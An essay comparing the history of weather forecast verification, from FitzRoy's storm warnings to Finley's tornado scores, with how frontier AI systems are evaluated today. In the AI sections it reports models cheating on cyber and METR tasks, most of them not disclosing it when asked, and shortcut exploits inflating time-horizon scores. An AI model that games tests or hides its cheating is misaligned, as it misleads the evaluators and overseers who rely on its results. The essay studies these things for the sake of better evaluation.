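# How weather services learned to check their own forecasts, and what bodies that evaluate frontier AI can take from it

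## What forecast verification and AI evaluation each check

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened and summarising how well they match. National weather services have built rules, scores and records for it since the 1860s. A much younger group of organisations evaluates frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. These evaluators test what the systems can do and how they behave, and a few also check developers' claims about safety. Both fields involve statements about how a complicated system will behave, and other people have to act on those statements before anyone knows the outcome.

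### Forecasts, observations and verification

A forecast is a prediction of the future state of the weather or of anything else. Robert FitzRoy, the naval officer who headed Britain's first weather office, chose the word with some care. To him, a forecast was an opinion that came out of "scientific combination and calculation", unlike the prognostications the public had been reading in almanacs. The BBC's *The birth of the weather forecast* quotes him as writing that the office's bulletins were not "prophecies and predictions".

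An observation is a record of what occurred, or a good estimate of it. Most observations come from instruments such as rain gauges, thermometers and satellites, but some come from people. The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022), the rule that governs forecast verification in the United States, also counts reports from human spotters, who notice tornadoes and flash floods that would otherwise go unreported. Observations contain errors too. *Forecast verification*, a reference website for meteorologists, says that "rightly or wrongly" meteorologists ignore those errors most of the time. This causes little trouble as long as the errors in the observations are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts.

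Verification puts the two side by side. For a yes/no forecast there are only four possible results, and meteorologists count them in a contingency table. The website gives this made-up example, a year of daily rain forecasts for one place:

| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 hits | 38 false alarms | 120 |
| No rain forecast | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives | 245 |
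| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The forecasts were right on 304 days out of 365, or 83%, but a forecaster who never predicted rain would have been right on 260 days, or 71%. So meteorologists also calculate narrower measures from the same table. The probability of detection is the share of rainy days that were correctly forecast, here 82 out of 105, or 78%. The false alarm ratio is the share of rain forecasts that were wrong, here 38 out of 120, or 32%. Skill is the improvement over a baseline forecast that needs no expertise, such as the long-run average or "the same as today".

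All of these numbers measure how closely forecasts correspond to events, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy called quality in a 1993 essay. He distinguished quality from consistency, which is whether a forecast matches what the forecaster believes, and from value, which is whether it helps anyone make a better decision. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality and almost no value. A forecast can also have low quality and high value. Where missing an event would do serious harm, as with fog at an airport, deliberately forecasting it too often may be the right policy despite the many false alarms.

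### Why weather services verify

The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of specialists, gives three main reasons for verifying forecasts: to monitor their quality over time, to improve them, and to compare one forecasting system with another. Monitoring becomes public reporting once a service publishes the results. The pattern of errors is more useful for improving forecasts than any overall score. *Measuring Forecast Quality*, from the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR, notes that such diagnostics often influence which parts of a forecasting model its builders work on next.

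Comparison is a sensitive use of verification, at least when it involves individual forecasters. The National Weather Service does not allow verification scores to set the criteria for rating a forecaster's performance, and wants individual scores kept confidential. It reasons that no two forecasters face the same run of weather, and that a score alone seldom captures the full quality of a set of forecasts. Managers may still treat an exceptional score as partial grounds for an award. Guidance in WMO's *Public Weather Services (PWS)* adds that a verification scheme must be fair, and forecasters must see it as fair, because it will not succeed without their support.

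A single number can't serve all these purposes equally well. The public mostly needs to know whether forecasts are getting better. A model builder needs to know where and when they go wrong, such as over mountains in winter, which a yearly average would hide.

### The weather institutions

Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, began in 1854 as the Meteorological Department of the Board of Trade, set up to collect observations at sea. It began issuing warnings after the Royal Charter storm of 1859, in which about 459 people died off Anglesey, by the Met Office's count. FitzRoy believed such storms could be forecast, and the Met Office records that he wrote the first public weather forecast on 31 July 1861, for *The Times*.

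The American service dates from February 1870, when President Grant signed a congressional resolution calling for weather observations and storm warnings. According to *Introduction to the National Weather Service*, published by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the government gave the work to the army's Signal Service because military discipline would probably make the observations prompt, regular and accurate. Soldiers at 22 stations telegraphed the first set to Washington that year. Congress moved the work to a civilian Weather Bureau in 1890. The Bureau later became the National Weather Service, which has been part of NOAA since 1970.

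The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs global forecasting models for its member states. It monitors its own forecasts continually, keeps a small set of headline scores on its website and publishes a detailed performance report every year. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, sets standard verification procedures so that national and international centres can compare their scores. According to WMO's *Forecast Verifications*, designated lead centres publish the results in a consistent form.

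### Who evaluates frontier AI

The British government's evaluator is the AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science and technology department. It dates from November 2023, and ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) during 2026. In November it published draft guidance for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from NIST, the federal standards agency. "Uplift" is the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system, and measuring it resembles measuring a forecast's skill over a baseline. NIST also runs a platform that grades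 models on data only NIST supplies, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, CBS News reported the following month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Among nonprofits, METR has one of the longer public records of evaluating AI models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Developers took part in most of them, but METR tested several Chinese models without their developers' involvement.

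Companies evaluate AI systems too, most often their own. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, for example, gives the company's own view of the dangers its models pose. Sometimes one company tests another's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each assessed the other's systems by the end of 2025.

Public leaderboards rank or track many models on a common measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a running record of this kind. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR posts the raw data and analysis code with the results. It skips some model releases for lack of capacity, so a model's absence from the page is not evidence of how capable it is.

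### Capability tests, safety tests and audits

A capability test measures what a system can do. The AI Security Institute tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, against closed models, which stay with their developers, on cyber tasks. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This is a fairly pure example of comparison, the third use of verification.

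Safety tests check how a system behaves or whether its safeguards hold. In July 2026 the same institute published tests of whether models cheat, described in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). All five models cheated on cyber tasks, and most did not disclose it when asked. Because a very capable model can do badly on a test like this and a weak one can do well, capability and safety results are poor evidence for each other.

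An audit examines the developer as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define it as rigorous third-party work, with deep access to non-public information, that checks a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. They describe four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They judged that auditing as they fully define it did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach the lowest level. Most outside assessment at that time covered capabilities and, increasingly, behavioural tendencies such as deception, with comparatively little attention to safety culture and internal governance.

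Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. A weather service usually can't verify a forecast in that sense. If it forecasts a 30% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast was neither true nor false, and the service can only judge how good such forecasts are over a long run of them. Some claims about AI can be checked as facts, but the ones people care about most, about how likely a system is to cause serious harm, are much more like the rain forecast.

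### A developer's claim as a forecast

When a developer states that a model poses little risk, it is making a forecast, and an outside evaluator who examines that statement has roughly the role of a forecast verifier. A clear recent example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The section covers the risk that AI systems speed up AI research and development. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

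METR's review resembles forecast verification, but only loosely. METR read a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public material and formed its own judgement, much as a second forecaster would from the same charts, whereas verification compares a forecast with what happened. In METR's companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can follow only part of METR's judgement. The claim about catastrophe is hard to score, since a year without one is what we would expect whether the risk was low or only moderate. The claim about the threshold is easier to check, because evidence could settle whether a model had crossed a stated line by a stated date, provided the line is precise enough.

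Weather services also differ from AI evaluators in who does the checking. ECMWF scores its own forecasts, and each local National Weather Service office verifies its own red flag warnings, which concern fire weather. Self-checking has problems in meteorology too, but outsiders can observe the same storm. An AI developer holds much of the evidence about its own systems, so third-party access to evidence is a much bigger issue than in meteorology.

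### A test result as a forecast

Most people care about a model's test results only because they are supposed to indicate how the model will behave once people are using it. The evaluator is therefore also a forecaster, and other people can check the evaluator's record.

METR has gone some way towards checking one of its own forecasts. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or "rogue replication", meaning AI systems that copy themselves and keep running outside human control. Three months later, METR revisited that conclusion when it evaluated the next such model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, which was in line with the existing trend, and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. So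 the earlier forecast held up. But the check was weak by meteorological standards, because METR carried it out itself and compared the forecast with another test instead of a record of what the model did in use.

A forecast also has to be specific before anyone can score it. Under WMO guidance, a verification scheme must specify the location, time and element (rain, wind, temperature) it covers. The equivalents for an AI system would include the model version, the safeguards around it, the tools it can use and the period for which the result should hold. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, for example, it had access to both the final model and a "railfree" variant, presumably one with its guardrails removed (METR, 2026). A result for one of these is not automatically a forecast about the other. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies often update their systems without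 giving outsiders access for a fresh assessment, and that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions change.

Meteorologists justify ignoring errors in their observations by saying that the errors are small. In AI evaluation the errors can be large, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. The model cheated on some of the tasks, and METR had to decide how to count those attempts. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to eWEEK's July 2026 report on the test. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable, but the scoring choice alone changed the result by a factor of more than twenty. The problem does not seem to be going away. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities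 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

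## Deciding what counts as a correct forecast

Anyone scoring a set of forecasts must first decide what counts as a correct one. METR's decision about how to count cheating changed one model's result more than twentyfold. In the 1860s, the decision whether to count storm warnings by coastal station or by stretch of sea did lasting harm to the reputation of Robert FitzRoy's work.

### The inquiry into FitzRoy's storm warnings

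When FitzRoy's office expected a gale, it telegraphed the ports along the threatened coast, which hoisted a drum or a cone on a mast. A warning was valid for 72 hours. The signal gave the wind's direction only as the northern or southern half of the compass.

Two branches of the Board of Trade checked whether gales followed FitzRoy's warnings. FitzRoy's department compared its register of warnings with coastal observations, made at most twice a day, and with whatever newspaper extracts and statements from ports it could collect. From July 1861 the Wreck Department ran a separate check, in which coastal observers, mostly coastguards, recorded the weather for 72 hours after each warning. FitzRoy resented this check, but Burton (1989), in *The history of the British Meteorological Office to 1905*, thinks his own department's was hardly systematic.

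FitzRoy died in April 1865, and the Board of Trade arranged an inquiry. The Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, nominated the scientist Francis Galton, who chaired the committee. The Board nominated Thomas Farrer, one of its secretaries, and the Admiralty nominated Frederick Evans, a naval officer in its hydrographic department. Galton and Farrer had both doubted FitzRoy's methods while he was alive. The three men consulted FitzRoy's deputy, Thomas Babington, reviewed the work of FitzRoy's department, and compared its warnings with the Wreck Department's observations. They reported to Parliament in April 1866.

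The committee's main complaint was that the forecasts rested on no stated rules. Babington told its members that nobody could write the method down as laws or pass it on as instructions, according to the Royal Meteorological Society's *History Group Newsletter* (2015). They also thought the warnings ambiguous. When FitzRoy protested that some of the Wreck Department's observers did not realise a signal distinguished only two directions, the committee took this as further proof. These are fair criticisms. Other people can't properly test or carry on a method that exists only in the heads of two men. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Thomas Milner Gibson, the former minister in charge, later told the Commons that the government had struggled to find anyone willing to do what FitzRoy had done.

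Galton went further and wrote out the rules he supposed the department was using. If a forecast rests on three rules, each right 80% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. On this reasoning, a forecaster who uses more rules makes worse forecasts. Burton objects that Galton treated the rules as unrelated, when several signs of the same storm may support one another. Galton's calculation is right only when a forecast depends on every rule being right. Suppose instead that a storm has a 50% chance, and that three signs are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If all three point to a storm, the odds of one are 4 × 4 × 4 to 1, or about 98%.

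The committee recommended ending the daily public forecasts immediately, as it considered them inaccurate and of no proven use. It wanted the storm warnings to continue, because they had been "to a certain degree successful", but asked the office to define the principles behind them and test those principles against observations. It also suggested that forecasters predict the direction of each gale as specifically as they could without publishing the prediction, which would have built up a record of direction forecasts before any sailor had to rely on one.

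### Counting by station and by sea area

The unfavourable figures in the committee's report came from counting a separate warning for every coastal station. Burton gives the example of the north-east coast of England, where the Wreck Department had nine observers between Scarborough and Berwick. If FitzRoy warned that coast and one station recorded a gale while the other eight recorded slightly weaker winds, the committee counted one correct warning and eight wrong ones, a success rate of 11%. The modern Met Office would treat the stretch as one sea area, Tyne, and count one correct warning out of one.

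Burton recounted some of the 1863 warnings both ways, from the same observations:

| Warnings issued | Stations warned | Stations with a gale | Sea areas warned | Sea areas with a gale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 72 | 17 (24%) | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| 10 June | 72 | 31 (43%) | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| 21 November | 49 | 36 (73%) | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| These three days together | 193 | 84 (44%) | 37 | 28 (76%) |
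| All of December | 387 | 236 (61%) | 76 | 68 (about 90%) |

The December row is better evidence because it includes every warning issued that month. Burton picked the three days at random, but on the condition that one of them had gone notably badly. Both counts leave out gales that arrived without a warning.

Burton concludes that the committee's figures were unfair "by even the crudest of assessments". That seems too strong, since the area count is generous. A gale at any one station makes the warning correct for the whole area, so larger areas tend to produce better scores, and a single area covering all of Britain would make almost every warning a success. When FitzRoy complained about the committee's figures, it replied that if he warned a whole district, the gale ought to reach most of the places in it. On 26 December 1863 he warned 72 stations, and only 14 of them recorded a gale,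 but the area count gives him successes in 9 of 14 sea areas.

The two counts measure different things. A fisherman deciding whether to leave Whitby that morning needs to know about Whitby, while the captain of a ship bound down the coast needs to know about the whole stretch. FitzRoy thought of his warnings as applying to districts. He objected to the station count in the first draft of his 1862 report, but withdrew the objection after a letter from the President of the Board of Trade. So the Wreck Department had a consistent rule from early on, but it tested a claim that FitzRoy did not think he was making. His signals were also ambiguous, because a drum on a mast at Whitby could easily be read as a forecast for Whitby.

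The committee's report contained a third count. William Sykes, the MP for Aberdeen, told the Commons that by the report's figures FitzRoy had made 414 predictions in the three years to 1865, and that 75% were right about the storm and 38% about its direction (Hansard). "Right" meant only that a gale followed within two or three days. Each prediction must have been a larger unit than a station warning, because there were 387 station warnings in December 1863 alone.

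Other choices besides the unit also affected the score. The observers stood on land, where the wind is usually weaker than at sea, which lowered FitzRoy's score. The 72-hour window raised it, since some warnings probably got credit for the wrong gale. The score also depended on how strong a wind had to be to count as a success. In figures for 1884, which Burton reproduces, gales followed 66% of the Meteorological Office's warnings, but the office also counted strong winds below gale force and so claimed 86%.

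American meteorologists ran into the same difficulty with an army sergeant's experimental tornado forecasts for June 1885. In *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, Hazen counted by fixed district and found 8 successes, 32 false alarms and 13 misses, a score of 15%. Murphy (1996) reports in *The Finley Affair* that the score rose to 49% when Hazen instead gave credit according to each tornado's distance from the centre of a district.

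### Who stopped the warnings

The public forecasts went first. The last one in *The Times* appeared on 28 May 1866, and the public got no more until 1879.

The storm warnings ended later and for a different reason. In July 1866 Stafford Northcote, the new President of the Board of Trade, correctly told the Commons that the inquiry wanted storm predictions to continue, though without directions (Hansard). In August the Board asked the Royal Society for its views on the inquiry's report. The Society's President and Council replied in October that the warnings rested on "rules mainly empirical" and that a scientific body should not take them on until they had a stricter basis. The Board then suspended them from 7 December. Northcote explained the following February that if the Society would not prophesy, nobody could expect the Board of Trade to do so (Hansard). The Society's new Meteorological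 Committee, which included Galton, took charge in January 1867. In June it was still declining to send warnings while it collected the information it needed to frame rules (Hansard).

The inquiry committee had written in its report that weather prediction was the part to postpone if money was short. This gave ministers some defence against criticism, and Stephen Cave, the Board's vice-president, read the passage out in the Commons. But the new committee had a grant of about £10,000 a year, close to what the inquiry had asked for, so money was not especially short.

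Ports, scientific societies and MPs protested, and the Board eventually told the committee it would lose its grant unless it dealt with storms. The Royal Meteorological Society dates the return of the warnings to 30 November 1867 and the first signals to the following January, while Burton has the first stations joining the list on 28 December. The new messages only reported a storm already blowing elsewhere on the coast, and sailors had to work out whether it was coming their way. The office did not forecast storms again until March 1874. As late as 1887 its head, Robert Scott, wrote that the principles in use were mainly FitzRoy's, so the long wait had not produced the strict rules the Royal Society wanted.

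The gap may have led to more deaths. In 1867, 1,333 people died in wrecks on and near British coasts, compared with between 516 and 933 in every other year of the decade. Burton warns against reading too much into so few years. The number of people in danger was also highest in 1867, which a stormy year would explain equally well. The Board revived the Wreck Department's method of checking and then dropped it, partly because sheltered coastal stations did not represent the open sea. The 1866 figures had the same defect, but Burton found no sign that anyone went back to them.

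### Stating the latitude

In 1889 the American meteorologist Henry Helm Clayton proposed a rule that might have shortened the argument over FitzRoy. He accepted that anyone judging forecasts has to allow some latitude, since a very specific forecast is more useful but also more likely to be wrong. But he wrote, in a sentence Murphy quotes, that the latitude "ought to be definitely stated", so that personal judgement and bias could not influence the result. Clayton did not say in that sentence when to state the latitude, but his reason implies doing so before the results are in, because someone who sets it afterwards can choose it to get the verdict they want. He also wanted clear public definitions of the weather being forecast.

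The British office sorted its own daily forecasts into complete successes, partial successes and failures. Its tables show complete successes rising from 28% in 1879 to 51% in 1885, but Burton notes that the terms had no rigorous definition. The rise may therefore reflect better forecasts or more lenient judging.

### One AI model, three results

AI evaluators have to make the same decisions, and they also control the conditions under which a model works. One example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that compares AI agents. In one of its tests, *CORE-Bench Hard*, an agent receives the code behind a published scientific paper and has to install it, run it and answer questions about the results. To compare models on equal terms, HAL ran them in a standard harness, which is the software around a model that supplies its tools and instructions and manages its work from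 step to step.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in that harness. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it scored 78%. The score rose to 95% after HAL's team corrected grading errors by hand. Sayash Kapoor announced the result in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

The harness also changed which model scored higher. In HAL's standard harness, the older Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by 51% to 42%. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 won by 78% to 42%. Kapoor was unsure why, but suggested that the newer models were better tuned to Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that had helped weaker models now hindered newer ones. In either case, using the same harness for every model had not made the comparison fair.

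The grading errors resemble the argument over latitude. HAL's team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a statistical range around their results. Where the three runs had given identical numbers, the range had zero width, so an answer that differed only by a tiny rounding error was marked wrong. The team had fixed the latitude in advance, as Clayton would have wanted, but had accidentally set it at zero for these tasks. They also accepted some answers that the agent had reached by correct but unexpected methods, and removed one task because a dataset it needed was no longer online.

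These corrections look justified, but only one entry on the leaderboard, the Opus 4.5 run in Claude Code, has a hand-checked score. The other agents may have lost marks to the same errors, so 78% is still the fair score to compare with theirs.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes two more cases. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit on how much text a model could process and produce on a set of cyber tasks from 10 million tokens (word fragments) to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once human reviewers excluded successes that the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts.

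### Which conditions evaluators publish

For most entries, HAL's leaderboard lists the harness, the model and its reasoning setting, the cost, the number of runs and whether HAL has reproduced the result. It also offers encrypted records of what each agent did. That is more than most evaluators disclose. Kapoor complains that most published results for AI models leave out the harness. But 47 of the 49 entries in *CORE-Bench Hard* are based on a single run, so readers can't tell how much those scores would change if HAL ran the test again.

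OpenAI wants reports to state the claim that a test is meant to support, along with the exact system, its tools and safeguards, and the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money. Evaluators should also explain how they looked for cheating, refusals, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. The claim is the most useful item because the right harness depends on it. To find out what a capable user could get out of a model, an evaluator should use the strongest credible harness. To compare two models, an evaluator should hold the conditions steady or choose a standard set of harnesses beforehand. The Wreck Department had no stated claim to work from when it checked FitzRoy's warnings.

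OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding tool. This is reasonable, since many customers use the models that way, but it also gives OpenAI, an interested party, some influence over how its models are tested.

### Fixing the rules in advance

An evaluator who publishes the conditions only afterwards can still try several and report the most convenient. The usual remedy in science is preregistration, or recording the plan before running the study. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to publicly register their methods, thresholds and expected results before the run, and to say which departures from the plan they will allow. Some researchers already do parts of this. For *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), a study of how the harness affects results, the researchers drew 50 tasks from a public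 set of 200 before running any model and removed none afterwards.

A stricter version appears in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026). "P-hacking" means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first tested 14 existing models in 11 configurations. In March 2026 they registered the datasets, the configurations and the rules for reading and excluding answers, then applied them to six models released later. They could not have tuned the rules to those models' results, because the models did not exist yet. This is about as close as an AI test has come to weather forecasting, where forecasts have to be issued before the weather occurs.

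Rules of this kind stop both the evaluator and the developer from choosing a favourable way of counting after the event. They also make disagreements come up earlier. If FitzRoy and the Board of Trade had had to agree in 1861 on what a warning at Whitby meant, they would have argued about districts before either side knew which answer would favour it.

A grading rule can be the same for everyone from the start and still be faulty. TAU-bench, a test in which agents help simulated customers, had such a rule. It graded an attempt only if the conversation ended in a particular way. One type of agent often finished its work, sent a closing message and left, so the test recorded some solved tasks as failures. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) compares 27 archived runs pair by pair and finds that grading every attempt reverses the order in 48 of 351 pairs, or about one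 in seven.

Evaluators also cannot foresee every fault. When HAL's team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and many of the grading errors appeared only once agents were strong enough to reach the awkward cases. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) preregistered its hypotheses, scoring rules and statistical models, but a software bug still created a false gap of 48 percentage points in one set of scores. The researchers caught it by reading the raw answers next to the scores. They also departed from their plan in places. They had promised fresh test questions for a second phase, but reused some from the first. Because the plan was preregistered, readers could see these departures.

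Evaluators will sometimes have to change a rule after seeing results. The change does the least damage if they keep the old score visible, explain the correction and apply it to every model, including those nobody has complained about. METR did much of this when it enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software. According to OpenAI, METR announced the change and retested models under the new conditions.

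## Measuring skill against a baseline

Reporting only the percentage of correct answers can mislead people, even when an evaluator fixes every rule in advance and applies it to everyone. American meteorologists discovered this in 1884, in the first season of the tornado forecasting experiment whose June 1885 forecasts Hazen later rescored.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

The experiment belonged to the army sergeant John Finley. Twice a day from March to May 1884, he stated for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States whether conditions favoured tornadoes. He scored "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none. Murphy puts the combined results into a contingency table, which Finley himself never drew up:

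| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. He published his percentages in July, and in September the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time, without studying the weather, would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

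So Finley would have scored a higher percentage by never forecasting a tornado. But his forecasts contained information, since a tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of the others. The percentage didn't reflect this because nearly all the occasions had no tornado. Gilbert thought Finley was wrong to treat a correct forecast of "no tornado" as if it were as difficult as a correct forecast of "tornado".

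### The replies of Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle

Gilbert began by leaving out the 2,680 easy successes. That leaves 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado, or one occurred, or both. He had 28 hits, which gives a ratio of 0.228. Gilbert was not satisfied with this either, because the ratio tends to be higher for common events whoever makes the forecasts. So he also removed the hits that luck would explain. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, he could have expected to catch 51 × 100 ÷ 2,803, or about 1.8, of the 51 tornadoes. Gilbert subtracted these from the top and bottom of the fraction:

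(28 − 1.8) ÷ (123 − 1.8) = 0.216

The logician C. S. Peirce answered in November. He imagined a forecaster who is infallible on some fraction of occasions and guesses at random on the rest, and worked out what fraction would reproduce Finley's table. When a tornado is coming, this forecaster predicts it on all of the infallible occasions and on a few of the others by luck. When no tornado is coming, only the guesses produce tornado forecasts. The guesses contribute the same rate in both cases, so subtracting one rate from the other leaves the infallible fraction. Finley predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised false alarms on 72 of the 2,752 quiet occasions:

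28 ÷ 51 − 72 ÷ 2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Early in 1885 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed multiplying the share of tornado forecasts that came true by the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, after correcting both for chance. Tornadoes followed 0.280 of Finley's forecasts of a tornado and 0.009 of his forecasts of no tornado, and multiplying the difference by Peirce's 0.523 gives a score of 0.142. Doolittle pointed out that a forecaster who is wrong every time also gets a perfect score of 1.

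In 1888 Doolittle also corrected Finley's original percentage for chance. Random forecasts in the same proportions would have been right about 2,655.6 times. Finley was right 52.4 more times than that, out of a possible 147.4, for a score of 0.355. Heidke published the same score in 1926, and meteorologists have called it the Heidke score ever since.

| Score | Finley's result | Later names |
|---|---|---|
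| Finley's percentage | 0.966 | Accuracy, fraction correct |
| Gilbert, before removing chance | 0.228 | Threat score, critical success index |
| Gilbert, after removing chance | 0.216 | Gilbert skill score, equitable threat score |
| Peirce | 0.523 | True skill statistic, Hanssen and Kuipers discriminant |
| Doolittle, 1885 | 0.142 | Square of the correlation coefficient |
| Doolittle, 1888 | 0.355 | Heidke skill score |

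Most of the later names come from people who reinvented the scores without knowing of the originals. Murphy, an expert on the subject, learned only while researching his history that Doolittle had devised Heidke's score first.

### Why one table gives such different scores

The four scores corrected for chance all depend on the same quantity, the 26.2 hits that Finley made beyond the 1.8 he could have expected from luck. They differ mainly in what they divide it by. Peirce's score divides it by 50.1, the number of extra hits a perfect forecaster would have made. Gilbert's divides it by 121.2, which is the 26.2 plus all 95 of Finley's errors, and Heidke's divides it by 73.7, which is the 26.2 plus half the errors. Heidke's score is therefore Gilbert's on a different scale, and the two always rank forecasters in the same order. Doolittle's first score is lower than the rest because it is the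 product of two fractions.

Peirce's score can rank forecasters differently from Gilbert's, because false alarms hardly affect his score when the event is rare. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, with the same 28 hits, his Peirce score would have fallen from 0.523 to 0.497, and his Gilbert score from 0.216 to 0.130.

Whether false alarms should matter that much depends on how the harm they do compares with the harm of a miss, as with fog at an airport. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, the army's General William Hazen (not the Hazen who rescored the 1885 forecasts) stopped tornado forecasting in 1887, in the belief that the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes.

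Even specialists can misread a single number. The odds ratio, another common measure, is the odds of a tornado after a tornado forecast (28 to 72) divided by the odds after a "no tornado" forecast (23 to 2,680), which comes to about 45. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian research centre CAWCR, explains this as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit. That can't be right, because 72 of the 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.

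### The case against a single number

Doolittle did not maintain that the score Heidke later reinvented had "any scientific value". He objected that Finley's percentage averages two different kinds of forecast. By Doolittle's own 1885 measure, 92% of Finley's success with tornadoes was skill and 85% of his success with quiet weather was chance, so an average describes neither. Removing the chance from such averages, he wrote, "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". He had already said that "no single numerical expression" could be a proper solution for forecasts with three or more possible outcomes.

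The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen extended the objection to forecasts in general. In 1893 he compared putting a number on the worth of a prediction to putting one on the value of a person or a nation. He preferred to list the weather that followed each forecast. In Hamburg in the summer of 1883, cold weather followed 50% of the month-ahead forecasts of "warm" and 54% of those of "cold", so these forecasts were close to worthless. For daily forecasts the figures were 8% and 95%, which shows without a score that they were much better.

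Skill is also harder to measure when the outcomes have an order, such as cold, normal and warm. Livezey, of the National Weather Service, criticises the version of the Heidke score that climate forecasters commonly use, partly because the size of an error does not affect it. A forecaster who predicts "warm" before a cold season scores the same as one who predicts "normal". Livezey recommends the Gerrity score, which takes the size of the error into account.

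Doolittle and Köppen's objection is weaker when someone has to choose between forecasters, because choosing requires a ranking. In *Transformed Skill Scores*, Fowler, Bullock and Brown call skill scores "inherently problematic" because they reduce many dimensions to one, but expect people to keep using them. One compromise is to report two or three narrow measures side by side, as is done with detection and false alarms in the American targets for tornado warnings.

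### The general formula and the usual baselines

Heidke's score is one case of a general formula, which works with any measure of accuracy and any baseline:

skill = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) ÷ (perfect score − baseline's score)

*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines the skill score as the gain over the baseline as a share of the largest possible gain. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number.

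The choice of baseline can change a forecaster's skill from positive to negative. Measured by accuracy, Finley's skill was 0.355 against chance, but against a constant forecast of "no tornado" it was (2,708 − 2,752) ÷ (2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86. The skill of the made-up rain forecasts near the start of this history depends less on the baseline, because rain is common. It is 0.61 against chance and 0.42 against never forecasting rain.

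Weather services mostly use three baselines, which the Developmental Testbed Center's *Binary Categorical Skill Scores* lists among its reference forecasts:

- Chance means random forecasts, usually issued in the same proportions as the real ones.
- Climatology means the long-run average for the place and season.
- Persistence means forecasting that the present weather will continue. Nobody can calculate it from a contingency table alone, because the table does not record the order of the days.

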